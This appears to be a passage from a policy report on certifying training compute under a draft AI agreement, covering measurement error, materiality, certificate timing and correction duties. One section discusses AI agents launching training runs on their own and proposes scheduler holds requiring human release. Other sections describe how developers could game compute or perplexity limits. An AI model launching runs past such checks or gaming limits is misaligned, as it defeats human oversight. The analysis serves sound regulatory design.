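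Schedule C should therefore group experiments by project and give each project's total compute and largest run. It should also identify any run that started from a model produced by another run. An officer can check this in the files, whereas whether the experiments shared a purpose would be open to dispute.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A language model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. Generating the answers is the same kind of work as serving customers, so a sensor may not distinguish the chips that do it from inference chips. The draft agreement includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training but doesn't settle whether generating the answers counts as training.

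If the computing used to generate answers for training doesn't count as training, a company could leave much of a run's computing out of Schedule B. A workable rule would count those hours whenever the answers are used to update the model, unless a customer requested them. Without that exception, companies that train on customers' conversations would have to count their ordinary service as training. Request logs would record who requested each answer.

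The draft agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models applies to each run separately. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same old model would therefore each comply, even though they total 9 × 10^23 FLOP. All ten would need approval, so inspectors could refuse the later ones if they knew that the runs built on one another.

This is why clause 3 requires naming the model each run started from. Schedule B should also give the total training since the agreement took effect, including any smaller runs in the chain. The implementing law could require a company to deposit a digital fingerprint of every model it holds on the first day, to keep it from passing off a new model as an old one.

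### Runs started by AI agents

AI agents already start training runs that no human has individually chosen. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent a research brief, a compute allowance and access to a shared cluster. Over about ten weeks, the agent submitted around 150 training jobs, the longest lasting about six days. People wrote the brief, amended it several times and declared each phase over. The agent decided what to test and changed the code.

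Other systems work in similar ways. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people set up and launched the search but did not choose any of the trials. The agents in *Athanor* (2026) request jobs, and separate software launches each job when it is ready. *AgentJet* (2026) deals with reinforcement-learning campaigns that last for days, during which the controlling software may start follow-up runs.

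The evidence from inside a leading developer is more mixed. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Use of the company's coding agent rose alongside them, but so did available compute. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

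The best-documented case is also small. Over ten weeks, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used about 2,400 chip-hours on a mixture of chips. Even if all the chips had been H100s at 40% utilization, the total would have been about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the approval threshold. The case shows that an agent can choose and launch a long series of runs, but not that agents are launching runs large enough to need approval.

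Clause 5 has to cover a forbidden run that an agent starts by itself. The wording "the company authorised no other run" would still be true in that case, so the draft states instead that no such run took place. That statement is false whoever or whatever started the run, although an officer who didn't know about it would not have lied.

Officers therefore need a way to find out, ideally before the run grows large. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could submit jobs only through the cluster's scheduler, and a developer could add a check there. The scheduler would add up the compute for all the jobs an agent had started under one brief. When the total approached 10^22 FLOP, it would hold the next job until a named person released it. The scheduler should count by brief because an agent may split its work into 150 small jobs without trying to evade a limit. The log should also name the person who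 wrote the brief.

A barrier in the company's own scheduler would not stop an agent that could rent chips elsewhere. Agents with access to a company payment account would also need a spending limit, and their purchases should appear in the records that the chief financial officer checks.

### Certifying facts or certifying controls

A company might prefer to certify only its controls, for example "we maintain procedures reasonably designed to detect undeclared runs". There is a fair argument for this, since a chief executive cannot personally know what 50,000 chips did, but she can know whether the company counts its chips and reviews its logs. Honest officers would have less to fear from signing, and inspectors could find fault with weak procedures before anyone broke the ceiling.

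A certificate that a company's compliance procedures are "reasonably designed" can be true while a forbidden training run is in progress. If an officer leaves a warehouse with 400 chips off her list of sites, the certificate may still be accurate, provided the company has a sensible procedure for counting chips that happened to miss the warehouse. Even if the procedure was poor, a trial would depend on what "reasonably designed" means, with experts on both sides. The agreement limits training, so at least one officer should have to state whether forbidden training took place.

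A certificate that covers only facts has the opposite weakness, because an officer is safer if she asks no questions. US financial law uses both kinds of statement, and section 302 requires officers to certify the company's controls as well as the accuracy of its report.

The draft does the same, but clause 7 lists events instead of using adjectives such as "adequate" and "effective". It states who counted the chips at which site, on what date, and what did not match. An officer can confirm that a count took place, and a prosecutor can prove that it didn't, more easily than either can establish whether a system is adequate.

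Clause 7 also produces evidence about clause 5. Suppose an internal check in February finds 300,000 chip-hours of unexplained activity at one site, enough for about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If Schedule D includes the finding, inspectors know which site to examine. If the officer has read the finding and leaves it out, she has knowingly made a false statement in clause 7.

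## Training-compute figures: measurement error and materiality

Schedule B of the draft certificate gives the compute that each run used. A company can't measure this figure directly and has to calculate it, and its assumptions can determine whether a run falls above or below the ceiling. The implementing law therefore has to settle how much error it tolerates and when an error is material, meaning important enough to make a certificate legally false.

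### Two ways to calculate training compute

The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = n × t × P × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips and t is the time they ran, in seconds. P is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, for the number format the company used. U is utilization, the share of that peak speed that the chips achieved.

The parameter method starts from the model:

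C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, processed in training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of 6 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model processes the text and makes its prediction, takes about two operations per active parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

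Counting all parameters instead of only the active ones can greatly increase the compute estimate. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with all of them.

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation. It works for any training technique and exposes less of the model's design, but the parameter method can assign operations to particular techniques.

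The two results are often not independent, so a match between them may not give an officer any confirmation. Engineers commonly calculate utilization (U) by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If they put that value into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × N × D. An independent check needs utilization measured by the chips' own performance counters.

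Those counters include some work that the parameter formula omits. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The counters then give a figure about a third higher than the formula does, even if nobody has made a mistake, so the law has to specify which method to use.

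### How closely the methods agree

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test the simple formula. Erben and colleagues used the formula to get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This was about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, which included the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts. Only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and the gap would grow if long texts became the norm.

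Hardware-based and parameter-based estimates agree less closely across many models. Erben and colleagues compare 23 pairs of estimates from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the methods usually agreed, and differed by at most a factor of two, even when analysts had to guess some inputs. These are mostly outsiders' calculations from published details, so a developer with complete logs should do better.

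The suggested guidance combines the two estimates using the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so it is a poor choice for enforcing a ceiling. Suppose one method gives 0.85 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 1.20 × 10^24, a typical gap. The ordinary average, 1.025 × 10^24, is over the draft agreement's ceiling, but the harmonic mean, 0.995 × 10^24, is under it. It would be safer to use the higher estimate unless the company can explain the gap.

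Confusing number formats can cause a larger error than any of these. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If a company trains in 8-bit arithmetic and measures utilization against the 8-bit peak speed, but enters the 16-bit peak in its calculation, it reports about half the true figure. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

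### The European Union's counting rules

The EU already asks developers for training-compute estimates. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to make the estimate. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

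A developer may use any method, provided that in its "best judgement" the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. It must document the method, its assumptions and the uncertainties. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. (The draft agreement's 16-bit conversion makes its count slightly different.)

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the forward passes that generate synthetic data (training material produced by the model itself or by another model), unless that data is public. It also includes compute used to generate data that the developer then discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

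When counting training compute, the European Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, exploratory research and calculations repeated to save memory. It also leaves out the compute used to train a larger model that a smaller one learns from, and to train auxiliary models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues would not count any of the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because generation doesn't directly update the model's parameters and the data resembles what people write. Whether this compute is counted can decide whether a run is legal. Suppose a model with 14 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 0.84 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected by the developer from 10 trillion that a model of the same size generated. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 10 trillion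 took another 0.28 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's rule counts all of it, which brings the total to 1.12 × 10^24, above the draft agreement's ceiling. If the developer counted only the generation of the tokens it kept, the total would be 0.87 × 10^24, below the ceiling.

An AI agreement should use the EU's rule, since otherwise developers could move computing out of the training run and into preparing its data. Excluding failed experiments would suit the agreement less well, because inspectors would want to know about an undeclared run even if it failed.

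### A run close to the ceiling

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. At full speed, each chip performs 989 trillion operations a second, so the full run would total 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows this total multiplied by four utilization rates, with the EU's margin then applied to each result.

| Utilization | Reported compute (10^24 FLOP) | True compute, if within 30% of the report |
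|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| 35% | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| 40% | 1.03 | 0.72 to 1.33 |
| 45% | 1.15 | 0.81 to 1.50 |

The run reaches the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP at 39% utilization. Using the same chips for the same month would be legal at 35% utilization but illegal at 40%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for training language models, so an inspector who could verify only the chips and the dates would know only that the total was between 0.51 and 1.54 × 10^24 FLOP.

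With a 30% margin of error, a company can be sure that its true figure is under the ceiling only if its reported figure is below about 0.77 × 10^24, because 0.77 × 1.3 is about 1.0. A company that expected 40% utilization would have to stop training after 22 days to be sure. If the law required only that the reported figure be under the ceiling and allowed any error within the margin, the ceiling would in practice be 1.3 × 10^24.

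A margin this wide is more reasonable in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings extra duties and a developer that is unsure can notify the Commission anyway. Under the draft agreement, a company unsure whether a run will exceed 10^22 FLOP can likewise ask for approval, but approval is usually not available for runs above the ceiling.

The margin also doesn't distinguish honest officers from dishonest ones. Suppose three officers each certify a run like this one with a figure below the ceiling.

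Alice certifies 0.97 × 10^24 FLOP. Her engineers followed a documented method and calculated 38% utilization from the simple formula, which missed some of the computation on long texts. If it missed as much as it did for Llama, the true figure is 1.04 × 10^24. Ben certifies 0.90 × 10^24 because his staff copied a 35% utilization rate from last year's run. Nobody checked this run's logs, which recorded 42% and give a figure of 1.08 × 10^24. Carla has read a log that recorded 45%, which gives a true figure of 1.15 × 10^24, but she tells her staff to use 35% and also certifies 0.90 × 10^24.

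Alice made an honest error of 7%, Ben was careless and is 20% out, and Carla lied by 29%. All three figures are within a 30% margin. The EU's wording would not excuse Carla, since 0.90 wasn't her best judgement, but a prosecutor would have to prove what her judgement was. It would be easier to prove that she had seen the log, and the certificate should be worded so that this is enough. (How the law should treat Ben depends on the mental element of the offence.)

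### Materiality in accounts, emissions and nuclear material

US securities law has no fixed percentage threshold for materiality. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Accountants often treated errors below 5% as immaterial, and in 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned them not to rely on that figure alone. A small misstatement can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement or a regulatory requirement. The staff also warned that deliberate misstatements may be unlawful even when they are small.

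The materiality test from securities law transfers well to a compute ceiling. If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a 3% error in a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would not change what an inspector does, but a 3% error that lowers a run's reported figure from 1.02 × 10^24 to 0.99 × 10^24 would hide a violation. However, the securities test relies on many court decisions about what shareholders care about, and a new treaty would have no comparable decisions to draw on.

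The EU's emissions trading system sets numerical thresholds for materiality. An independent verifier checks each plant's annual report of its carbon dioxide emissions. The materiality level is 5% of the reported total for most plants and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. A smaller error can still be material if it could affect how the authority treats the report, and the operator has to correct even immaterial errors that the verifier finds. Separate rules limit measurement uncertainty, with a limit of 1.5% for fuel use in the strictest tier.

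Plants can meet these levels because they can weigh or meter the fuel they buy and burn. Compute estimates aren't that accurate yet, and the 6% gap for Llama would exceed either level. The distinction between measurement uncertainty and misstatement is still worth copying, because it lets a regulator require better instruments without accusing anyone of lying.

Nuclear inspectors face a problem closer to the one in an AI agreement, because a small fraction of a large quantity can be dangerous. At each stocktaking, a plant adds the material it received to its opening stock, subtracts what it shipped, and compares the result with the amount it measures on hand. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because measurements are never perfect, so inspectors check whether measurement error can explain it.

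Nuclear inspectors also use an absolute quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant because that is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the significant amount. A percentage error that would be acceptable in financial accounting is therefore too large here, so inspectors add cameras, seals and more frequent checks. The limit on unexplained chip-hours is set in FLOP for the same reason.

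### A tiered rule, tested against rounding down

One possible rule would combine the deliberate-misstatement test from securities law, the duty to correct from emissions trading and the absolute quantity from nuclear accounting. It would require more accurate figures for training runs near the ceiling.

| Reported compute | Method | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Either formula, with documented assumptions | 30% |
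| 5 × 10^23 FLOP or more | Both formulas, with utilization from hardware counters; the higher result counts | 10% |

The company would add the margin to its estimate, and the total would have to stay under the ceiling. With a 10% margin, the highest figure it could report would be 0.91 × 10^24. Honest developers would lose about 9% of the permitted compute, compared with 23% under a 30% margin. That loss seems reasonable, since the ceiling is itself a best guess. The Llama comparison suggests that 10% is achievable for ordinary pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It may be too strict for reinforcement learning or for runs that mix number formats. Regulators should test the margin on completed runs before anyone faces prison over it.

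Errors within the margin would need correcting in the next certificate, while larger ones would need correcting within days and would trigger an early inspection. Any error that hid the fact that a threshold had been crossed would be material, however small, and so would any figure the officer knew to be false. The provision on knowingly false figures has to cover the inputs as well as the total, so Schedule B would list the chips, hours, number format, utilization, parameters and tokens for each run.

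Carla could still report 0.90 × 10^24 under this rule, since adding 10% gives 0.99 × 10^24. But she would also have to enter 35% for utilization when the log she read recorded 45%, so the prosecutor would not need to prove the true number of operations.

Someone more careful than Carla would avoid false inputs and instead make a series of favourable choices. She could leave out the hours lost to restarts, round utilization down, drop a short final phase of training and use the lower of two token counts. She could defend each choice as a judgement, but five choices that each lower the figure by 2% would together lower it by almost 10%.

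Requiring the reported figure plus 10% to be under the ceiling removes most of the benefit of underreporting within that margin. If the true figure is no more than 10% above the reported one, it must also be under the ceiling. An executive could hide a violation only by reporting a figure that the true one exceeds by more than 10%. The law could also require companies to round up, and to fix their counting method before the first run and use it for every later one.

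Inspectors should look at the direction of errors as well as their size. If a company is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, the chance that ten independent estimates will all be too low is about one in 1,000. Such a record would justify asking why the company hadn't corrected its method, but it wouldn't prove fraud, because an honest company that always used the simple formula would also underestimate each time.

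A company could also fail to record utilization so that no log could contradict its reported figure. As with unexplained chip-hours, the law should then assume a high value, here 60%, the top of the normal range. The 1,000-chip run would count as 1.54 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company would not benefit from missing logs.

### Perplexity as an alternative

Even an accurate compute figure is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is getting rougher as developers learn to train better models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The draft agreement's ceiling is far lower, but it would also permit more capable models every year.

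Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a different quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. For each token in a test document, testers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

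loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower values, so a limit would be a level that developers promise not to go below. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki proposes that developers stop at a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732.

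Small errors would matter a great deal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An error of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to more than five months of progress at the earlier pace and a little over three weeks at the later one.

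Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The measure covers only pretraining, so it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can amplify bad behaviour.

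His other objection, which matters most for a certificate, is that developers could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost. According to 机器之心's account, they could, for example, change how the learning rate falls at the end of training without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss. A company could therefore produce a model that really does have a higher loss and certify that loss truthfully, whereas to understate its FLOP it would have to report a false number.

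Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could cheat on a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that, but to catch subtler versions they might have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had suppressed. If a developer changed its training objective for ordinary reasons, it could also be unclear whether that counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

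Comparing companies requires a common unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 190. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.54. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.

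The companies would also have to use the same test documents. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample was small. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. Its contents would have to stay secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to do badly on the test, whereas companies normally have an incentive to train on test material to improve their scores.

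The officer's certificate would then need to identify the model file the testers received, confirm that it was the company's best pretrained model, and state that nobody had deliberately raised its loss. The last statement is about motive, so it is much harder to prove false than a count of chips or hours. A better clause would list the training objective, data mixture and learning-rate schedule, along with every change since the previous model, and leave inspectors to judge why those changes were made.

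FLOP is therefore a better quantity than loss to certify under criminal penalty, though inspectors could also measure loss themselves. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees. If those evaluators measured loss, the officer would only have to certify that she had given them the right model.

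## When certificates are due: before a run or after a period

A company can state how much compute a training run used only once the run is over, and by then nobody can prevent it. An officer could therefore sign at two different times. A pre-run certificate describes what the company plans to do, while a periodic certificate describes what it did in the past quarter or year. (The early version of California's SB 1047 asked for both.)

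The pre-run certificate lets inspectors prevent a violation. If the plan shows 2 × 10^24 FLOP, they refuse approval and the run never starts. But the company may change the plan a week later.

A periodic certificate contains facts that an officer can check against logs, but it can arrive very late. A run on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization that starts on 1 January reaches the draft agreement's ceiling on 30 January. A certificate for that quarter, due a month after the quarter ends, arrives on 30 April, when the company has already had the finished model for three months.

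### Why a false prediction is hard to prosecute

Suppose an officer certifies in February that a run will use 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and it uses 9 × 10^23. The prediction was wrong, but she lied only if she expected or intended something else when she signed. Engineers extend runs for ordinary reasons, such as a model that is still improving. A prosecutor would have to prove what she expected or intended in February, and the overshoot doesn't prove that.

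Courts can punish a dishonest statement of intention. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings and buy horses and vans, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to criminal mail fraud in 1896. Such cases depend on evidence of the real intention, such as a letter or a second set of plans, which a careful company may not leave behind.

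A better pre-run certificate would therefore say as little as possible about the future. It could certify present intent, the resources already committed and a maximum, as in this original draft:

1. The company has reserved the chips in the attached schedule for this run, for the dates shown.
2. The code, data and starting model now loaded on those chips are the ones that inspectors approved.
3. The scheduler is set to stop the run at [number] FLOP.
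4. The highest estimate of this run's compute in any company document is [number] FLOP.
5. The company has no plan, budget or contract for training this model beyond the limit in clause 3, apart from those listed.
6. I intend to keep the run within that limit.

All six statements are true or false on the day she signs, and inspectors can check the first three that day. Clauses 4 and 5 replace a question about her state of mind with one about documents, so a single memo with a higher figure could show that the certificate was false, though the prosecutor would still have to show that she knew about the memo. Clause 6 adds little unless somebody can prove that she intended the opposite.

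The limit has to be in FLOP because reserved chip time only loosely limits how much computation a company can do. A company that reserves 1,000 H100s for 24 days and expects 40% utilization plans to use at most about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. At 60% utilization, the same chips would perform 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the ceiling.

### Six points at which a company could notify

Erben and colleagues divide the development of a large model into six points at which a developer could notify a regulator. The last column of the table adds a judgement about what an officer could certify at each point.

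| Point | Usual timing | What the company knows | What an officer could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size, the most compute it could have | Chips ordered and contracts signed |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data | That a draft plan exists |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested settings and a better compute estimate | The test results and the range of estimates |
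| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | All six clauses above |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute use | Actual utilization |
| Completion | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | The final total | The compute used |

Erben and colleagues choose the resource commitment as the point for notifying regulators. By then, the company has a high-confidence estimate and a planned minimum and maximum duration, and it hasn't yet spent most of the compute. Notice at the planning stage would give regulators the most time, but the estimate would be very uncertain. During the scaling experiments, the company may still change its methods. Once training starts, the company has committed its money and prevention becomes difficult.

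The drawback is that regulators get very little time to prepare. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its evaluation should require at least four weeks' notice. The study's timings are also rough. Its summary puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training, not days to two weeks. Developers don't publish their schedules, so Erben and colleagues relied on limited public data, informal conversations with employees and the assumption that companies plan carefully before spending large sums.

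That assumption is weaker for the runs that would need approval under the draft agreement. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take about three days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization and cost roughly $210,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A company that already has the chips could decide on Monday to start one and finish by Friday. The implementing law should therefore require approval first, then the certificate, then a wait of a few days, instead of relying on the company's planning to create a pause.

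### The EU's two-week rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP or after it learns that this will happen. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts, because they allocate compute in advance. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total later crosses it.

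Together with Erben and colleagues' timing, this rule allows a notice to arrive after training has begun. If a company commits its chips on 1 March and starts training on 5 March, its notice is due by 15 March, ten days after the start. This delay does little harm in the EU, where the run is legal and probably lasts for months. Under the draft agreement, a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s would be more than half finished by then. The EU deadline works for notification, but if a company needs permission to train, the deadline has to fall before the run starts.

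### How other regimes combine plans and reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare what their chemical plants did and what they expect to do. For plants handling chemicals with ordinary industrial uses that could also help to make weapons, the state must declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the end of the year, and the next year's expected activities at least 60 days before that year begins. If a plant adds an activity later, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. For the most dangerous chemicals, which include nerve agents, the forecast is due 90 days before the year begins.

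US regulations give companies earlier deadlines than the treaty gives the government. Plants report past activities by 28 February and expected ones by 30 September, which leaves officials about a month to compile the state declaration. An AI agreement would need a similar gap, because the draft requires the state to report each run to the treaty body before the run starts.

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting for AI. Companies would have had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and very large computing clusters, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January (Federal Register 2024). Each notice would have covered plans for the following six months, so a run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it started. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. After any notice,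 a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. The proposed rule didn't require an executive to certify the notices, answers or confirmations.

It also had no equivalent of the convention's five-day rule. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run the following week would not have had to report it until 15 July. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days, so the run could have ended by late May. Companies usually plan runs of that size months ahead, which makes the gap less serious, but it would matter a great deal at the draft agreement's much lower thresholds.

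The rule never took effect. It was meant to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the revocation halted proposed rulemaking under the order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to revise or rescind policies that stemmed from the order. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still lists the rule as proposed in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department did collect the information once, through a mandatory survey in January 2024.

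The Trump administration has since drawn up its own framework for AI models. By October 2026 it had not published the framework, and even which models the framework covers was unclear, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

### A calendar for one developer

A hypothetical company wants to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the simple formula, this takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 and a half days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. The company asks for a maximum of 8 × 10^23 FLOP to allow for crashes and repeated work. One possible calendar, with invented deadlines, follows.

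| Date | Document | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Approval request with code, data, estimate and maximum | Head of compute |
| 26 February | Pre-run certificate, after approval | Head of compute |
| 1 March | The run starts | – |
| Within 24 hours of a decision to change the plan | Notice of material change | Head of compute |
| 25 March, a week after the planned finish | Completion report with the actual compute | Head of compute |
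| 30 April | Certificate for the first quarter | Head of compute and chief executive |
| 2 November | Forecast of next year's runs | Nobody certifies it |
| 31 March of the next year | Annual certificate | Head of compute and chief executive |

The approval request gives inspectors 30 days. The forecast, due 60 days before the new year as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, helps inspectors plan their visits. Requiring executives to certify the forecast would only encourage them to make it vague. The annual certificate would reconcile the four quarters, list every correction and give the cumulative compute for each model.

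A change would be material if it raised the expected total above the approved maximum, added chips or a site, or altered the code beyond the small changes the treaty body had already allowed. Smaller changes would go into the completion report.

Now suppose that on 12 March the engineers find the model still improving and want to train it on 7.5 trillion tokens. That would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ceiling but above the approved maximum. The company files a notice and asks for a new approval. The run can continue in the meantime, but it reaches 8 × 10^23 FLOP on 24 March. If inspectors haven't answered by then, the scheduler stops it, and no one has lied or broken the agreement.

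If the head of compute had instead read a memo in January that planned for 7.5 trillion tokens, clause 4 of her certificate would have been false on 26 February. A prosecutor could then charge her even if inspectors stopped the run before it reached any limit.

In another version, her certificate is honest, but somebody raises the scheduler's limit during the run without telling inspectors. The completion report must then either show that the run used 9 × 10^23 FLOP or give a false figure. This is the main reason to require certificates both before a run and later. The first fixes a number in advance, and the later ones make it a crime to hide a departure from it.

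Companies would be tempted to ask for a maximum just below the ceiling so that they never had to file a notice. The law could limit the maximum to a third above the company's own estimate, as in this example, unless inspectors accepted a reason for a higher one.

### Continuous training

Some developers may begin updating a model continuously instead of training in separate runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that notification should then depend on when the developer commits to a training regime that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

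Suppose a company permanently assigns 200 H100s to training one model from scratch. At 40% utilization, the chips perform about 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP a day. The model crosses the approval threshold on the second day and reaches the ceiling after about 146 days. No single day's training looks like a large run, and no quarter's training exceeds the ceiling, since 90 days comes to 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The company could treat each quarter as a run. Before each quarter began, the officer would certify the chips assigned, the scheduler's limit for the quarter and the model's total so far. The first certificate would be due before the company assigned the chips. Approval for the second quarter would cover only what remained under the ceiling. With a 10% error margin, training would have to stop after about 133 days.

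The company might then rename the model and start counting again. The European Commission's guidelines offer a useful rule against this. They treat everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new name or version number doesn't reset the total.

### The duty to correct

An officer may sign a certificate honestly and later learn that it was wrong. Suppose the chief executive certifies the first quarter's list of sites on 30 April and the next day discovers an unlisted warehouse with 1,000 H100s. If the law punishes only false certificates, she can stay silent until the next one is due on 30 July. In those 90 days, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling.

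US securities law distinguishes correcting a statement from updating it. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted that a company must correct a past statement of fact when it discovers that it was false from the start, but rejected a duty to update a forecast that later events made wrong. An AI agreement needs both duties, because a pre-run certificate can be true when the officer signs it and misleading two weeks later.

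The proposed US quarterly rule would have given companies 14 days to complete a deficient filing, but only after the department told them it was incomplete, so it wouldn't have helped with a warehouse that only the company knew about. The EU has a better rule for one narrow situation. When the Commission accepts that a model above the compute threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the developer learns that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

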